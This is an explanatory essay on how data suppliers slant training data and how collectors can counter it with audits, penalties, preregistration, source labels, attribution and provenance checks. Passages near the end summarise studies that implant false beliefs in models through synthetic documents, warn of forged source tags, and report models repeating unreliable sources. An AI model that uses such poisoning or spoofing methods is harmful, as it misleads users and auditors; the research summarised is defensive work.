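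Suppose two raters ask a chatbot that says "pleased" about 65% of products and always gives both of them the same answer. Under the rule that subtracts agreement on different products, which was meant to make lazy answers unprofitable, they average 0.455 points, compared with 0.08 for honest raters. They earn this even if the chatbot's answers have nothing to do with the products. The same problem arises when a developer uses peer prediction to score several language models against each other, because models trained on similar text may share mistakes. To avoid rewarding agreement alone, the collector needs some answers from a source it trusts, so it still has to do some checking.

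### Does pay spoil the data?

Santy and colleagues argue that the problem starts with how platforms organise the work. Platforms split jobs into tasks that take seconds, and they pay for speed. Workers lose interest and take shortcuts, so the platforms add more rewards and tighter controls, which reduce interest further. Santy and colleagues oppose aggressive policing of AI use and propose tasks that people would want to do properly, including games, with money as an occasional incentive.

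Part of Santy and colleagues' evidence is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who were promised a reward for drawing spent significantly less of their free time on it afterward than the others did. Their rewarded drawings were also rated slightly lower than those of children who got no reward or an unexpected one. This is weak evidence about annotators, because few of them would label thousands of images for fun. Santy and colleagues also cite studies in which higher pay led to better work.

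Their better examples are Wikipedia and Reddit, where people produce valuable text without pay. But the people most willing to write for free about a product or a war often care what readers conclude. A collector who relies on personal interest instead of pay may get fewer careless suppliers but more interested parties.

Experiments could show which effect is larger, but researchers seldom check. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with help from AI and found only 12 that discussed how their incentives might have affected the results. The few that deliberately varied the incentives reached different conclusions about whether incentives made a difference.

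## How much do audits, verified records and prior commitments help?

If payments depend only on what suppliers report, the hospital group can't afford one large enough to outweigh the implant maker's $5 million in extra sales. Checking a few dozen records costs much less, and the group can reuse the checked records when it trains its model.

### Drawing serial numbers

In a random audit, the collector picks records to check by a draw that the supplier can't predict or influence. Suppose hospital registers, which list the serial number of each implant fitted, include 1,000 of the maker's implants. The maker has handed over 909 follow-up records and withheld 91 failures. The hospital group draws ten serial numbers at random from the registers and looks for those records in the maker's file. If one is missing, the group asks the clinic that treated the patient, which still has its copy of the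 failure report.

The chance that ten draws miss all 91 withheld records is

909/1000 × 908/999 × … × 900/991 ≈ 0.38.

With 50 draws, the chance of missing every hidden record falls to 0.7%. This chance depends on the share of records hidden and hardly at all on the total, so 50 draws would work about as well if the maker hid 9,100 failures among 100,000 implants. Smaller lies are harder to find. If the maker hid only ten of its 1,000 records, 50 draws would miss them all about 60% of the time, but hiding them would lower the reported failure rate by less than a percentage point.

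The draw has to come from a list the maker doesn't control. If the maker supplied the serial numbers, it could leave out the same 91 implants, and the group could check every number on the list without finding anything wrong. The maker must also hand over its file before the draw. If it knew the 50 numbers in advance, it could include those records and hide others.

A draw from the registers can't reveal invented records, because an implant that never existed has no entry. To find those, the group has to draw from the maker's file and look up each serial number in the registers. If the maker had added 9,000 invented successes to 1,000 real records, about nine draws in ten would pick an implant no hospital had fitted. Either kind of draw can reveal a failure the maker relabelled as a success, if the clinics' own records are right. Neither helps if every record is present and accurate but the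 maker stopped following patients after two years.

### How large the penalty must be

Let G be what the maker gains if its lie succeeds, F the fine it pays if an audit exposes the lie, and p the chance of exposure. Assume that the group corrects its model after an exposure, so the maker loses G as well. Lying then earns (1 − p)G − pF on average, and the maker has no reason to lie if

p · (G + F) ≥ G.

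In words, the chance of detection times everything the maker loses if detected must be at least as large as the gain. For a gain of $5 million, the fine must be about $3.1 million with ten draws, but only about $38,000 with 50. If the maker can keep its extra profits after being detected, the condition becomes pF ≥ G, and the fine must exceed $5 million even with 50 draws.

But a $38,000 fine wouldn't stop smaller lies. Suppose the maker's profit rises in proportion to how far it understates the failure rate. Hiding a single failure is then worth about $50,000 and has only a 5% chance of being found in 50 draws, so the fine would have to be about $950,000. For small lies, the chance of detection and the gain both grow roughly in proportion to the number of hidden records, so a fine of $1 million is enough to deter a lie of any size. That is far less than the billions of dollars that the quadratic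 score required.

Such a heavy fine for one missing record is fair only if the maker hid it, and the record may instead have been lost, as when a clinic's letter goes astray. If 1% of an honest maker's records look suspicious for such reasons, 50 draws will find at least one of them about 39% of the time. The group could ignore a single suspicious record and act only on two or more. That would reduce the chance of falsely accusing an honest maker to about 9%, and a maker that hid 91 failures would still be caught 95% of the time, but a maker could then safely hide one failure.

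Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, account for false accusations when asking how much to audit. They study applicants who want a favourable decision from a model and can fake some of their information. In their example, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught carries a penalty of 1, so getting caught leaves him 2 worse off than faking successfully. Overstating his assets costs 0.2, while honestly earning a credential that would also get him accepted costs 0.6. With a 5% chance of detection, the effective cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so he fakes, but with a 40% chance it rises to 1.0, so he earns the credential.

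The applicant would already stop faking at an audit rate of 20%. Checking more often wouldn't change his behaviour, but it would cost more and expose more honest applicants to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that welfare is highest when audits are just frequent enough to deter gaming.

Applicants in this model respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so rare checks with severe penalties can deter them as well as frequent checks with mild ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers frequent checks and mild penalties. The law also limits how severe a penalty can be, and a small maker may go bankrupt before it has paid the fine.

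### Whom to audit

A collector with many suppliers may not be able to audit them all. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, studied this problem for agencies that give out resources such as loans and housing based partly on what applicants report about themselves. They found that when everyone who scores above a threshold gets the resource, the best policy is to give everyone who could have gained by lying the same chance of being audited.

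Suppose a hospital group approves every maker with a failure rate below 3%. Twenty makers claim to qualify, and the group can afford to audit five, chosen at random. Each maker faces a 25% chance of an audit, so lying doesn't pay if the fine is at least three times what approval is worth. If the group audited some kinds of claim more often than others, a dishonest maker would choose a kind that it audited less.

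The group shouldn't audit a claim that it already knows to be true. But working out which suppliers could have lied can be computationally hard, and when the resource is scarce, auditing the winners with equal probability is only approximately optimal. Estornell and colleagues also showed that, without audits, a fixed scoring rule must ignore self-reported information completely to give nobody a reason to lie.

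Both papers consider people who report on themselves to a model, not suppliers of its training data. The same condition for deterrence applies to suppliers, but they may be harder to punish. A model's mistakes may come to light years later, when nobody can tell which supplier's records caused them. The collector therefore has to audit the records before training and keep a list of the ones it used.

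### What a small trusted set can do

The records that a collector has verified independently form a trusted set. A small trusted set gives only a rough estimate on its own. If the true failure rate is 10%, the rate among 50 randomly chosen patients has a standard error of about four percentage points. The hospital group would need 900 patients to reduce that to one point.

A trusted set is more useful for choosing between answers that the untrusted data suggests. In the earlier example of 100 clinics, the files from 60 show a failure rate of about 1% and the files from the other 40 show about 10%. If the group verifies 100 random records and settles on 10% when it finds at least four failures, it will choose wrongly less than 2% of the time, whichever rate is true. It can then use all the records from the clinics that agree with the verified records.

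*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops a general theory of this idea, called the semi-verified model. The collector has a large data set in which a share α of the records are fair draws from the population it cares about. It doesn't know which records these are, and the rest can be anything, including records an adversary designed to mislead it. The collector also has a few verified records from the same population.

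The method first uses the large data set to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. It then uses the verified records to choose from the list. The list can be short because false records either resemble the real ones, which limits the damage they can do, or look very different and form a separate cluster. When a quarter of the data is real, the data set can hold only about four clusters of that size. The number of verified records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the length of the list requires only a few more.

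This works even when most of the data is false, but the guarantee gets weaker as the real share shrinks. For an average, and when α is at most one half, the error is roughly at most

σ / √α,

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Here σ measures how widely the real data is spread. Collecting more data at the same α doesn't improve this bound.

The bound is useless for individual implant records. An outcome coded as 0 or 1 with a 10% failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.3, so if 40% of the records are real, the bound allows an error of about 47 percentage points. The collector can reduce this by treating each clinic's failure rate as a single data point. If every clinic has 1,000 patients, honest clinics' rates have a standard deviation of only about one point, and the allowed error falls to about 1.5 points. Knowing which records came from the same source therefore helps a lot.

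*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier methods could produce only inaccurate lists of candidates, so the answer chosen using trusted data could also be far from the truth. It cites work from the same year that called the best achievable error rates for semi-verified learning an open question.

A collector may also be able to let the supplier train the model and verify only the result. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies a verifier that has some random data of its own and exchanges messages with an untrusted party that proposes a model. It focuses on cases where checking that the model is approximately correct takes significantly less data than learning one would.

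With a trusted set, the group can estimate how heavily a sole supplier filtered its records, which it can't do from those records alone. Suppose the maker has records for 100,000 implants and hides 9,100 of the 10,000 failures, choosing them without regard to the patients' characteristics. By comparing the supplied records with a trusted set of several hundred patients, the group can estimate that it should multiply the model's odds of failure by about 11 for every patient. If the model gives a heavy patient odds of 1 to 50, the corrected odds are 11 to 50, a failure probability of 18% instead of 2%.

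The maker's file still contains 900 failures, enough to estimate how the risk varies with age and weight, while the trusted set is too small for that. But if the maker mainly hid failures in heavy patients, one factor won't correct the model for everybody. The group would then need enough trusted records to estimate a separate factor for heavy patients.

### Predicting how suppliers will misreport

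Verified data can also help a learner anticipate false reports it will receive later. Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal learning from verified training data*, modelled this as a Stackelberg game, in which the learner first commits to a linear model trained on verified records. Suppliers then see the model and alter their inputs to get the prediction they want, but incur a penalty that grows with the square of the change.

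If w is the model's list of weights, x the true input and z the prediction that the supplier wants, the supplier chooses the false input x̂ that minimises

(w · x̂ − z)² + γ‖x − x̂‖²,

where a larger γ makes lying more expensive. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, write the solution, the resulting prediction is

(w · x + a · z) / (1 + a), with a = ‖w‖² / γ.

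The resulting prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the supplier wants. The learner can therefore choose w so that this average, rather than the honest prediction, is as close as possible to the true outcomes.

Bishop and colleagues' main example is health insurance, where customers might report false information to get a lower quote. Suppose γ is 4 and each point on a health risk score adds $1,000 to the yearly cost of covering a customer. A customer with a score of 10 will cost $10,000 but wants a quote of $5,000. If the insurer charges $1,000 per point, she reports a score of 9 and pays $9,000. If it charges about $1,170 per point, she reports about 8.5 and pays about $10,000, which covers her cost.

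The quote is accurate even though the customer lies more than before. The strategyproof rules aim instead to make honest reporting the best choice. Here, a customer who truthfully reports a score of 10 is penalised and now pays $11,700.

The method was more accurate than existing methods on two real data sets, on medical costs and red wine, with simulated manipulation. Bishop and colleagues report that it halved the mean squared error in some experiments. Wang and colleagues later found a way to compute the solution more than 20,000 times faster in some tests, which makes large data sets practical. One NeurIPS referee for *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020) called the model natural but said its potential uses seemed narrow, and another doubted that the analysis could extend directly beyond linear regression.

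The method also requires the learner to know what each supplier in the verified sample wants and how much a supplier loses by lying. It is easy to guess that the implant maker always wants a prediction of no failures. But the implant maker misleads the model by withholding outcomes, while the suppliers in this game can only alter inputs.

### How sponsors affect medical trials

None of these methods helps if the maker chose a misleading measurement and then reported it accurately. To prevent that, the collector has to get the maker to commit to what it will measure before collecting any data. The best evidence on whether this works comes from medical research, because companies have long paid for trials of their own products.

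In 2012, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, compared industry-funded studies with others. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the review combined 48 papers and found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). If half of the other studies had positive outcomes, about 66% of the industry-funded ones would. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a 2017 update of 75 papers comparing more than 8,000 trials had similar results to earlier reviews.

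Companies may choose to fund more promising treatments, so the difference doesn't prove that they manipulate their trials. But the 2012 review listed conclusions unjustified by the data as one possible explanation. It found no difference between the two groups in other aspects of quality, such as the risk of bias. A collector who screens out badly conducted trials may therefore still get training data that favours the sponsors. The evidence is weaker in surgery, where five studies found a link between industry funding and positive results and six didn't.

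*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded jointly with others. These figures probably overstate how often sponsors get the result they want, because researchers are likely to cite successful trials more often. But a language model's training data would be skewed in a similar way if it included many papers discussing the same famous trials.

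### Committing before the result is known

A supplier makes a prior commitment by fixing what it will measure and report before it knows the outcome. This helps because a trial usually measures many things. Suppose a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly beneficial on any one measure. If a researcher tracks ten independent measures, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A researcher who can pick the measure afterwards can report that one, but naming a single measure in advance keeps the chance of a false positive at 2.5%.

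Clinical trial registries make such commitments public. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They searched for trials in government grant databases rather than in published papers, so they were less likely to miss unsuccessful ones.

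Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onward. None of the early trials had registered their outcomes in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, whereas all the later ones had registered there before publication.

No early trial was registered and every later one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin list several other changes. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The NHLBI was directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, while researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Papers also accounted more fully for what had happened to each patient. But about the same share of trials compared the treatment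 with a placebo (60% before and 64% after), so tougher comparisons probably don't explain the drop.

The choice of main outcome also changed, but this doesn't explain the drop either. By a rough count from the paper's tables, ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are presumably easier to improve than survival. Only four of the later trials used such a measure. But among trials whose main outcome was death or a serious event such as a stroke, seven of 14 early trials found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

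The most suggestive evidence comes from the later group, where 12 of the 25 trials found significant benefits on heart-related measures other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of these trials (48% to 56%), close to the 57% success rate of the early trials.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so some may have registered after data had started to come in. Kaplan and Irvin also found no link between industry co-sponsorship and positive results. Of the later trials, 23 had some industry funding or donated medicines, and 21 of those found no benefit. However, a public institute supervised these trials, so the finding may not hold for trials that a company runs alone.

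### Broken commitments

Researchers do not always report the outcomes they register. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review, found that in the median study, 31% of trials published a main outcome that differed from the registered one. The middle half of the studies ranged from 17% to 45%. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found a change in 130 of 389 trials with a clear outcome registered in advance, or about 33%. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals, or 27%.

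Some changes may be harmless. In the journals on digestive and liver disease, the most common discrepancy was a different time of assessment, which could mean only that a follow-up visit moved. But a maker whose implant wears out in its sixth year would also gain a lot by moving the assessment to the second year. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials switched their main outcome without mentioning it in their articles. The effect of the switch was clear in 16 cases, and in six of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

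Some researchers also register their trials too late. Nearly half of the colorectal cancer trials (49 of 101) were registered retrospectively. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, 92 of 559 trials were registered only after the study had finished, when the researchers could already know the results.

A public registry at least lets readers notice when a trial has switched its outcome. But a model trained only on published articles has no access to the original commitment, and the articles rarely mention the change. A collector can attach the registered outcome and registration date to each trial, and train on the registered outcome wherever the results include it. Where they don't, the collector can suspect that the missing result was unfavourable, which is the same scepticism that drives unravelling.

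A supplier can also use what it already knows when it chooses what to commit to. A maker that knows its implants wear out in the sixth year can register a two-year study. The hospital group should therefore set the study's length and define failure itself, or leave both to someone who doesn't profit from sales.

### Keeping suppliers in the dark

A supplier can slant its data more easily if it knows how the collector will use it. Suppose a fashion chain asks its store managers for sales forecasts. It uses some forecasts to allocate stock, which encourages managers to exaggerate, and others to set sales targets, which encourages them to report too little. Each extra coat in a forecast is worth $4 to a manager if the forecast decides her stock, but costs her $6 if it decides her target. If q is the probability that the chain uses it for stock, exaggerating by one coat earns her on average

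4q − 6(1 − q) dollars.

This is zero when q is 0.6. If the chain draws lots with those odds after the forecasts arrive, she gains nothing on average by shading her forecast either way. But the odds must match her actual interests, and she must not know the result of the draw beforehand. The chain also has to use some forecasts for a purpose it might not otherwise have chosen.

Audits need a different mix of openness and secrecy. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the firm announces how likely it is to detect a fake, and applicants consider this before they act. The hospital group should therefore tell suppliers that it will draw 50 serial numbers and what the fine is, but not which numbers it will draw.

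In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to tests of AI models. Like the implant maker, a developer that submits a model for testing wants a good result and can choose where to direct its effort. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by training for those tasks, even if the list leaves out abilities that matter to the public. Keeping the exact questions secret isn't enough, because the developer can still concentrate on the types of task it expects.

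Truong and colleagues propose drawing the tasks at random from a private pool. The developer then has a reason to improve on everything it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator hasn't thought of. This works best if the developer knows which abilities matter and believes the evaluator knows too. If the developer guesses that the pool contains only mathematics questions, it will still train mainly for mathematics.

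Each test reveals something about the pool, however. Suppose there are N possible tasks, the evaluator publishes k of them after each round, and the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter. After t rounds, the public's loss from the developer's specialisation is at most

4B · kt / (kt + N),

where B is the largest difference that a change of model can make to the score on any task. With 400 possible tasks and one published per round, this limit reaches 11% of its maximum after 50 rounds. With eight published per round, it reaches 50%. Testing on only one task per round leaks less, but the score is then much noisier, because its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

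The evaluator can restore the incentive by finding and filling gaps in its pool, for instance using complaints from users. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds using tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions for testing language models, with an evaluator that initially overlooked four of the eight skills involved. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With corrections, it rose at first and then fell. The simulated developer responds as the theory assumes, so these results don't show how much real companies would change their training.

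Keeping a test private makes it hard for outsiders to check it for mistakes or favouritism. An evaluator that corrects its pool of tasks quickly can risk publishing more of it, but creating new tasks takes work. HELM, a public benchmark suite for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

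## What can provenance records tell a learner or an auditor?

Audits cost money, so a collector that draws on thousands of sources can check only a few of them. When several sources report on the same cases, their disagreements give the collector some information about which sources to rely on, even without an audit.

### Three clinics and no answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had each assessed the same patients.

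Suppose three clinics examine the same X-rays and report whether each implant has come loose. Clinic A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The collector doesn't know these figures. It sees only that A and B agree on 74% of the X-rays, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If clinic i is right with probability aᵢ, whatever the true answer, let cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a clinic that guesses and 1 for a clinic that is always right. Then for any two clinics,

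2 × (share of X-rays on which i and j agree) − 1 = cᵢ · cⱼ.

The three products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's value, 0.64. So A's value is 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives the figures for B and C.

The collector can then do better than a majority vote. Suppose A reports a loose implant and the other two report an intact one. A's report multiplies the odds of a loose implant by 9 (0.9/0.1), and the other two reports together divide them by about 9.3. If half of all implants are loose, this one is about equally likely to be loose or intact, even though the vote was two to one for intact.

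Dawid and Skene's own method also handles clinics that miss loose implants more often than they raise false alarms. It starts with a rough guess at every answer, such as the majority vote, and estimates each clinic's error rates from those guesses. It then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The collector can't tell from agreement alone which side is right. Clinics that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do, so the collector has to assume the sources are mostly better than chance.

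Assuming that suppliers make independent mistakes is more dangerous when they have a stake in the result. Suppose the implant maker owns clinics B and C, which submit the same file, and the file is right 70% of the time. B and C agree on every X-ray, and A agrees with each of them on 66%. The formula gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 66%, so the collector would overrule A, the honest clinic, whenever it disagreed with the maker's file.

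The collector can correct this with outside information. If it knows who owns the clinics, it can count B and C as one source, although that leaves only two sources, too few for the method. It can instead verify some of the disputed X-rays. A is right in 79% of the disputes, so checking three gives a 99% chance of finding at least one error in the supposedly perfect file.

Sources can cause this problem without copying each other. If several makers sell the same type of implant, they may all overlook the same early signs of wear. A collector therefore needs to know who gains from each source's reports as well as how often the sources agree.

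### Labels in training text

Most text for language models isn't a table of several sources' answers to the same questions, but a developer can still label each document with its source. The model might then learn from the rest of the data which labels to rely on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with facts about 4,000 famous people.

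They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about these people under random aliases. Other training examples stated who an alias referred to, such as that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each of these statements carried one of two labels, both random strings of letters. Statements with one label always matched the answers in the training data, and statements with the other never did.

The researchers then trained the model on correct statements about new aliases, without any questions. Some statements had the reliable label and others the unreliable one. The model later answered questions about the new people better if their statements had carried the reliable label. Nothing in the second round of training rewarded this difference, so the first round must have changed how much the model learned from statements with each label.

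The effect was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in other model families and in an image classifier. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no firm explanation for it and used only artificial data.

The experiments didn't test forged labels, but one variation was similar. When the labels matched the truth in 95% of cases rather than 100%, the model's answers reflected false statements with the reliable label more than true statements with the unreliable one. The label outweighed answers in the training data that contradicted those false statements.

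A supplier could exploit this by building a good record on subjects it doesn't care about. If the implant maker publishes 950 accurate pages on anatomy and 50 false ones on its own device, 95% of its pages are accurate. A learner that gives the whole source one reliability rating will learn from the 50 false pages too. Estimating reliability separately for each subject would help, but it requires other sources on that subject.

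A new source may not even need a good record. On one test, the model did better with statements with a label it had never seen than with those with the reliable label. The researchers couldn't explain this result, and it reversed when they combined the two rounds of training.

The address of a real web page is already a kind of label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the address in front of each page for the first 90% of training. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This grouping is useful to a model, but it doesn't establish that the pages are trustworthy.

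### Recognising a bad source and ignoring it

A label can't help much if the model recognises a poor source and uses it anyway. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave language models invented documents styled after sources ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction. In the simplest task, the only document with an answer came from an unreliable source, and the instructions were to say "I don't know" without reliable information. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable answer nearly every time.

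All the models could say which sources were better when asked, but they often copied an unreliable document if it was all they had. A chatbot is in the same position when it searches for a subject that only an unreliable source covers. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, particularly if they reasoned at length before answering. These models were from the first half of 2025 or earlier. They read the documents in the prompt, so the test is weak evidence of what models absorb in training.

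In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 AI-written documents that supported a single false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. If the claim was plausible, for instance that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, the model usually kept giving the false answer, even after being told in a prompt that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles.

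Claims that contradict basic knowledge were easier to dislodge. A model trained to output the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. A note that the document was false weakened its effect only for such obviously false claims. This helps an interested supplier, because a false claim that a failure rate is 1% instead of 10% is plausible.

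### Models that name their sources

Labels could also help people check a model's answers. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer a question and then name the training document that supported the answer. Each of the 100,000 artificial documents they used had its own identifier and contained facts about invented people.

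When the model answered correctly, it ranked the right document first 47.3% of the time. This fell to 39.8% when the identifiers were random numbers instead of fragments of the people's surnames. A single identifier at the start or end of a document worked poorly, because the model linked it to the document as a whole rather than to each fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked, but made the training text about 80% longer. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Khalifa and colleagues suggest reducing this overhead by labelling only sources known to be reliable, but that would leave out the suppliers an auditor most wants to trace.

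Tracing an answer to a whole data set is easier than tracing it to a single document. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five data sets its own tag and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to add the matching tag to an answer when the prompt contains a debugging marker. The models named the right data set 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on average.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the data sets covered rather different subjects, such as invented authors, medical advice and hazardous knowledge. A separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters scored 98.0% and 98.6% from the finished answers alone, without access to the model's internal workings. Most of the task therefore seems to be recognising the subject.

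Two other tests are more convincing. In the first, the researchers turned open questions into multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter. Text-matching methods nearly failed on one data set, while the tagged models still did well. In the second, the researchers replaced the tag for the invented authors with 199 tags, one per author, and the tagged models beat the text-matching methods. Mo and colleagues don't know whether this would work with millions of overlapping sources.

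All of their experiments use correct tags, but they warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone trains a model to name the wrong source so that false information looks credible. A supplier can more simply forge the label before training. If the implant maker uploads its 909 records through a clinic's account, the model will learn to name the clinic. The tag would match the collector's log because the log would also name the wrong source.

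### Tracing an answer back to its data

Developers seldom train models to name their sources, so researchers also look for methods that can be applied after training. Training-data attribution is meant to identify which training examples are responsible for a given model behavior. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this is infeasible for every document in a large training set.

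Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Write ∇ℓ(z) for the gradient of the loss on training example z, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would alter its error on z. If q is the answer under investigation and n is the number of training examples, removing z changes the loss on q by roughly

(1/n) · ∇ℓ(q) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z),

where H describes how the average loss over the training examples curves around the trained parameters. The number is large if the parameter changes that help the model with z also help it with q. For large models H is far too big to calculate exactly, and researchers use approximations. Mo and colleagues add that the estimates can become unstable when a model goes through several stages of training with different goals.

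Even an exact calculation of each record's influence would miss two ways to mislead a learner. If 250 documents all make the same false claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless. Withheld records have no influence to measure. The implant maker's 909 records give a failure rate of about 1%, and deleting one of the 900 successes would change that rate by a thousandth of a percentage point. The error comes from the 91 failures the maker withheld, which can't be found by ranking the records it supplied.

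In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) have a more modest goal. They rank the documents that best support an answer, which gives an auditor a short list to read, but they don't try to determine which documents caused the answer. To check the rankings, they wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and used them to train nine models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They then asked the models questions that could be answered only from these articles.

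They also made the search deliberately hard. Some questions were embedded in a story or surrounded by irrelevant text. For every article, the collection contained decoys that shared its subject and much of its wording but lacked the facts needed for the answer. A method that only looks for similar text will tend to pick the decoys.

The best of eleven existing search methods put a correct document among its top ten 37.3% of the time. A method that also compared the models' internal activity on the document and the answer reached 42.3%. A ranking system trained on examples with known sources, using the decoys as wrong answers, did best at 52.2%. It beat the existing methods in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question type.

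So in nearly half of all cases, an auditor could read ten documents without finding the source. Li and colleagues searched a few thousand articles and their variants, and each fact came from a single article. A commercial model trains on billions of pages, many of which repeat each other, and an auditor would rarely have examples with known sources to train a ranking system on, so accuracy is probably much lower for such a model.

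### What an outsider can check

An outsider who can't trace answers may still be able to check what a collector says about its data. The simplest record is a form that the creator of a data set fills in. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes such a form, with questions about who created the data and for whom, who paid for it, whether it is a sample from a larger set, and how the creator chose the sample. Honest answers from the implant maker would reveal the scheme, but the maker fills in the form itself, and nothing in the form tests its answers.

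Even simple facts in provenance records are often missing or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, traced the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text data sets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the data sets lacked a licence, and more than half of the licences given were wrong. Anyone can look up a licence, so descriptions of a supplier's motives or selection rules, which are harder to check, are probably less accurate.

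Cryptographic signatures can reveal some kinds of tampering. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signing images, video and other files. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if any part of the file does. It adds a description of where the file came from and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file and the description are unaltered.

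Meeting the standard doesn't show that the description is true. If the implant maker signs its 909 records, every signature will be valid, and the learned failure rate will still be 1%. Signatures are more useful if the clinics sign the records and number them consecutively at the time of each operation. The maker can't alter these records, and dropping one leaves a gap in the numbers. The clinics also have to publish their latest number, because otherwise the maker could drop records from the end of the list without leaving a gap.

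A signed data set does not prove which data a model trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a remedy called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a verifier the training data in the order it was used, the training settings and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier picks some stretches of training, reruns each from the saved copy at its start and compares the result with the next saved copy. The match is only approximate because hardware introduces small random differences.

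Another test takes less computation. Models briefly fit the examples they have just seen unusually well, so a saved copy should have a noticeably lower loss on the data that supposedly came right before it. Both tests caught a wide range of simulated cheating, but small additions are harder to find. If the developer lied about one of a thousand stretches of training and the verifier repeats 50 at random, the verifier has a 5% chance of picking the false one. The verifier also needs access to the data and the model, which developers would presumably give only to an auditor bound to secrecy. Even a perfect proof that the maker's records went into the model would not show that the maker sent all of them.

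Sometimes the developer refuses to cooperate. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer that trains a model on a clinic's private conversations with patients and claims to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. The usual check, a membership inference attack, tests whether particular texts are easier for the model to predict than they should be. In the paper's example, this check wrongly supported the developer's claim every time. A lower score is supposed to mean that the model trained on the text. The stolen conversations scored 0.411 after the developer had paraphrased them, while the ChatGPT conversations scored 0.115 simply because they were easier to predict.

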